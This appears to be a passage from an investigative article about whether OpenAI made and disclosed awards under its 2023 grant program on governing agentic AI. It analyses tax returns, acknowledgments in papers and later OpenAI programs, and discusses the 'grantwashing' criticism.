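Most of the call's questions were about how to build or test something, and it omitted most of the white paper's questions about what companies should have to do. This suited a program aimed at usable results within a year. The omitted questions included several whose answers could have imposed duties on OpenAI, such as whether deployers should have to show users an agent's reasoning. Nothing on record shows that OpenAI left them out for that reason. They were still eligible, since OpenAI described its list as a summary of some key areas and said it was open to proposals on other questions about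 governing agents. A legal scholar, for example, could have applied to study how developers and deployers should share liability.

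## Selection, payment and the public record of awards

OpenAI very probably made awards under the program, but no public list of recipients is known, nor is the number of awards or their total value. On the call's page, OpenAI now tells visitors that the program has closed and invites them to watch for future opportunities. The front page of its grants website directs them to active programs.

### What OpenAI has said about the awards

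The best evidence that OpenAI awarded grants is Shavit's talk to the OpenAI Forum, which the company posted on 26 April 2024, eleven weeks after its planned date for notifying applicants. Shavit said OpenAI had "allocated a whole bunch of large grants to various folks" to research the white paper's questions, and that results were still to come.

He was a lead author of the white paper and a colleague of the person who ran the program, so he is probably right that it made awards. But "a whole bunch" could mean five or fifty, and "large" is an odd word for grants of at most $100,000. He may have been speaking loosely, and he may also have been counting grants that OpenAI had approved but not yet paid, since selection was subject to compliance checks. The transcript is also rough (it seems to render "OpenAI" as "APREA" at one point), so its exact wording is unreliable.

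The speaker in the talk referred to the program's leader as "Rosie". She may have been Rosie Campbell, whom the podcast Knowledge Distillation introduced as a member of OpenAI's policy research team. If so, the team behind the white paper probably ran the selection too. OpenAI has not said how many people applied.

Projects that started soon after notification would have ended between May and October 2024. There is no known OpenAI publication that collects their results.

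### Looking for recipients

Researchers usually acknowledge their funders, so papers provide some public record of Superalignment grants. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), an author with the initials RS acknowledges support from Stanford Data Science and "an OpenAI Superalignment grant". OpenAI's nonprofit reported paying Stanford $524,000 for Superalignment research that same year. The two records are consistent, but they don't prove that RS's support came from that payment.

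No known paper, CV or university announcement credits an award under the agentic program, though university news, such as UMBC's, carried the call. This is weak evidence that no awards were made, because a researcher might thank "OpenAI" without naming a program, and an independent researcher might have produced a tool or a blog post with no acknowledgments.

Having written about the right subject is weak evidence that someone received a grant, because by 2024 many researchers were working on agents, with many sources of money. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), for example, applies the law and economics of agency to AI agents, with sections on monitoring, visibility and liability. The article would have suited the call well, but in the author's note Kolt thanks ten people and the audiences of five events and does not mention an OpenAI grant.

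### The nonprofit's tax returns

OpenAI was made up of a nonprofit and the for-profit companies it controlled. The nonprofit must file Form 990, a yearly public tax return that lists its grants of more than $5,000 to US organizations. It must also report grants above similar thresholds to individuals and recipients abroad. The smallest agentic grant was $10,000, so if the nonprofit paid for the program in 2024, the payments should appear in that year's return.

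The OpenAI nonprofit reported 22 grants totaling $7,610,333 in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024. None of the stated purposes mentions agentic AI.

| Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---:|---|
| 14 grants to universities and research groups | $4,927,000 | Superalignment Research Grant |
| Meridian Prime | $1,000,000 | AI Safety Fund |
| Operation HOPE | $500,000 | Research AI Economic Opportunity |
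| Turnio | $500,000 | LLMs for Education/Health/Economics |
| Center for AI Safety | $333,333 | Research to ensure AI Safety |
| Benefits Data Trust | $100,000 | OpenAI Economic Opportunity Prize |
| Digital Green Foundation | $100,000 | AI Small Scale Farming |
| Khan Academy | $100,000 | Khanmigo for School Districts |
| Recidiviz | $50,000 | OpenAI Foundation Day Grant |
| **Total** | **$7,610,333** | |

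The nonprofit reported no grants to individuals or foreign organizations above the thresholds. There can't have been smaller ones either, because the 22 grants add up to the total it reported paying in grants that year.

Only the last four recipients in the table received amounts within the agentic program's range, and their stated purposes differ from the program's. The Center for AI Safety's stated purpose is vague enough to cover work on agents, but the nonprofit had paid the center the same amount for the same stated purpose in 2023, before it could have chosen any recipients for the agentic grants.

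An agentic grant could still be part of a larger payment to a university. If Stanford had won one, for example, the person preparing the return might have added it to the Superalignment money. But the return lists two Superalignment grants to the University of Michigan separately, one of $102,000 and one of $170,000, which is some evidence against this.

The payment to Meridian Prime is the most likely to have supported research on agents. Meridian Prime's December 2024 call for proposals, *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation*, invited work on cryptographic identities for agents and on ways to detect agents that have been tampered with. It listed the white paper as relevant literature. OpenAI's $1 million may have paid for some of this research, but the call was a separate competition and came a year after OpenAI's own.

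### A program that does appear

The nonprofit did pay for a similar, earlier OpenAI program, the 2023 call on democratic inputs to AI. The nonprofit's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 lists a "Democratic AI Inputs Grant" to each of four US organizations, including Harvard and the University of Washington, and one to an individual in East Asia.

Other payments that seem to be for the same program have different labels. The University of Michigan received a "Democratic AI Processes Grant", the Institute for Meaning Alignment a "Democratic Fine-tuning Grant" and the University of Illinois "Inclusive.AI Gifts". Four payments to organizations abroad are labeled only "AI Research", although the nonprofit's note on monitoring its foreign grants describes only the democratic program. Someone who searched the return for the program's name would find five of about a dozen payments.

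So the absence of the word "agentic" in 2024 doesn't reliably show that a grant came from a different program. Size is an imperfect guide too, because several of the 2023 grants came to as much as $110,000, more than the $100,000 OpenAI had advertised. Michigan's $102,000 grant could therefore be a mislabeled agentic grant, though nothing suggests that it is.

The nonprofit's 2023 return also lists $106,000 paid to one individual in the United States for "Research Grants for AI Systems". Despite the similar name, this was not an award from the agentic program, which was still taking applications when the period covered by the return ended on 31 December 2023.

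### Who might have paid

The most likely explanation for the missing grants is that one of OpenAI's for-profit companies paid them. For-profit companies don't file Form 990, so their grants need not appear on any public list. In its 2023 return, OpenAI reported that its for-profit side gave more than $15 million in grants and API credits that year. The nonprofit's own grants came to $2.6 million.

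OpenAI's program for research on AI and computer security is a useful comparison. The terms that applicants accept in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program* name OpenAI Op Co, LLC, one of the for-profit companies. *OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program Highlights Pioneering Projects* (Anderson, 2024), a short trade-news item, listed David Wagner's lab at UC Berkeley among the recipients. Neither tax return contains a grant labeled as cybersecurity research, so an OpenAI program can have named recipients and still not be identifiable in the nonprofit's returns. The comparison is imperfect because applicants could ask for API credits alone, and there would be no cash grant to report for a lab that received only credits.

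The Superalignment money is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The nonprofit's 14 grants amount to just under half of the $10 million that OpenAI and Eric Schmidt had announced. The nonprofit may have paid the rest later, or the company may have paid it. The nonprofit also received $5.0 million in contributions in 2023, compared with $1,611 the year before and $4,433 the year after, and the public copy of the return omits the donor's name. If this was Schmidt's share, the nonprofit may have handled the outside donation while the company paid OpenAI's part directly. That would explain why the agentic program, which had no announced outside donor, is missing from the return. This is a guess based only on the timing and size of one anonymous contribution.

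Other explanations are possible:

- **A different label.** The 2023 return shows that this happens. But the 2024 list is short, and few of its entries could plausibly be agentic grants.
- **Later payment.** Compliance checks or a slow contract could have pushed some payments into 2025, which would put them in the next return. It is hard to believe this of every grant, since the projects were supposed to last at most eight months and most researchers would have needed the money to start.
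- **Few awards, or awards mostly in API credits.** A small number of cash grants would be easier to lose inside larger payments. Even one that the nonprofit paid and labeled clearly would have shown up, though.
- **No awards.** The return is compatible with this, but Shavit's account is not.

The return therefore makes it less likely that the nonprofit paid for the program in 2024 and labeled the grants clearly, but it does not show that OpenAI made no grants. If the company paid for them, the return and Shavit's remark could both be accurate.

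### What OpenAI disclosed about later programs

OpenAI has documented later programs better. *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (OpenAI, 2025) offered up to $2 million in total, in grants of $5,000 to $100,000, and identified the entity that would pay. The application page (OpenAI, 2025) added that OpenAI's safety systems organization was behind the program and that a panel of internal researchers and experts would review the proposals.

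In January 2026 OpenAI reported that it had received more than 1,000 entries and had notified the successful applicants. If every grant were for the full $100,000, the budget would cover 20 grants, and fewer than 2% of entries would succeed. If the average grant were $50,000, the budget would cover 40, or just under 4% of entries. People outside OpenAI still cannot make a similar rough estimate for the agentic program.

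OpenAI disclosed more about its grants for policy research in August 2026, when it named the 14 projects it had chosen, so anyone can look up what they produce. According to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, more than 400 people and organizations had responded, and the winners would share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in API credits. The cash averages about $71,000 per project, which would have been an ordinary award under the agentic program.

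Before the agentic call, OpenAI had already disclosed more about the democratic program than it would about the agentic one, so its disclosure did not quite improve steadily. The agentic program looks more like a lapse from a standard that the company had met once and later met again. Its small size is a poor excuse, since the policy program was small too.

### The "grantwashing" criticism

Critics of the mental-health program called it "grantwashing". They argued that small grants from a company cannot pay for adequate studies of the harm its products may do, so the company gets credit for supporting research with little risk of unwelcome findings.

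Some of this also applies to the agentic program. Its grants had the same $100,000 ceiling and could last at most eight months. These limits rule out some of the research that the call invited, such as long studies of displaced workers. A study of how often real customers approve harmful actions would need a deployer's records, and OpenAI did not promise any data. OpenAI also chose the topics and, as far as anyone knows, the winners.

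The complaint about money is weaker for other questions on the list, since even the smallest agentic grant would have covered participant payments for an online experiment like Yan's several times over. Mental-health research is often harder to do on this scale because it may involve vulnerable people and effects that take months to appear.

Speed was also useful because companies were already building agents in December 2023, and a careful five-year study would have reported on systems that nobody used any more. A program that decides quickly can fund a first test of a safeguard, and a larger funder can then pay to repeat promising work. Small grants also let a funder try more ideas and take chances on people without a university post. But this case for small, fast grants depends on other researchers being able to find the results, and without a list of awards, nobody can check whether the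 program worked this way.

OpenAI seems not to have publicized the winners, which counts slightly against the charge of grantwashing, because a company that wanted the grants mainly for its reputation would normally announce them. However, OpenAI did get press coverage for the launch, which may have been most of the reputational benefit available.

OpenAI's later grant terms partly address the worry about influence. *Teen development research grants* (2026), a call OpenAI opened in September 2026, made independence one of the criteria for proposals and required applicants to disclose conflicts of interest. Grantees must also send OpenAI a final report on every funded project. These rules make it easier to see when a researcher has a stake in the results, but they don't remove OpenAI's own stake. A panel of OpenAI's internal experts and advisors still reviews the applications, and OpenAI may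 give preference to research involving ChatGPT.

A company can deal with that problem more directly by giving the money to somebody else to distribute. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI committed $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, an outside fund. That equals 75 agentic grants of the maximum size. OpenAI has also kept its in-house programs. *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (Waters, 2026) describes a fellowship, running from September 2026 to February 2027, that gives outside researchers stipends, technical support and access to OpenAI's models. Its subjects include oversight of agents, so researchers can again get OpenAI funding for some of the questions in the 2023 call.
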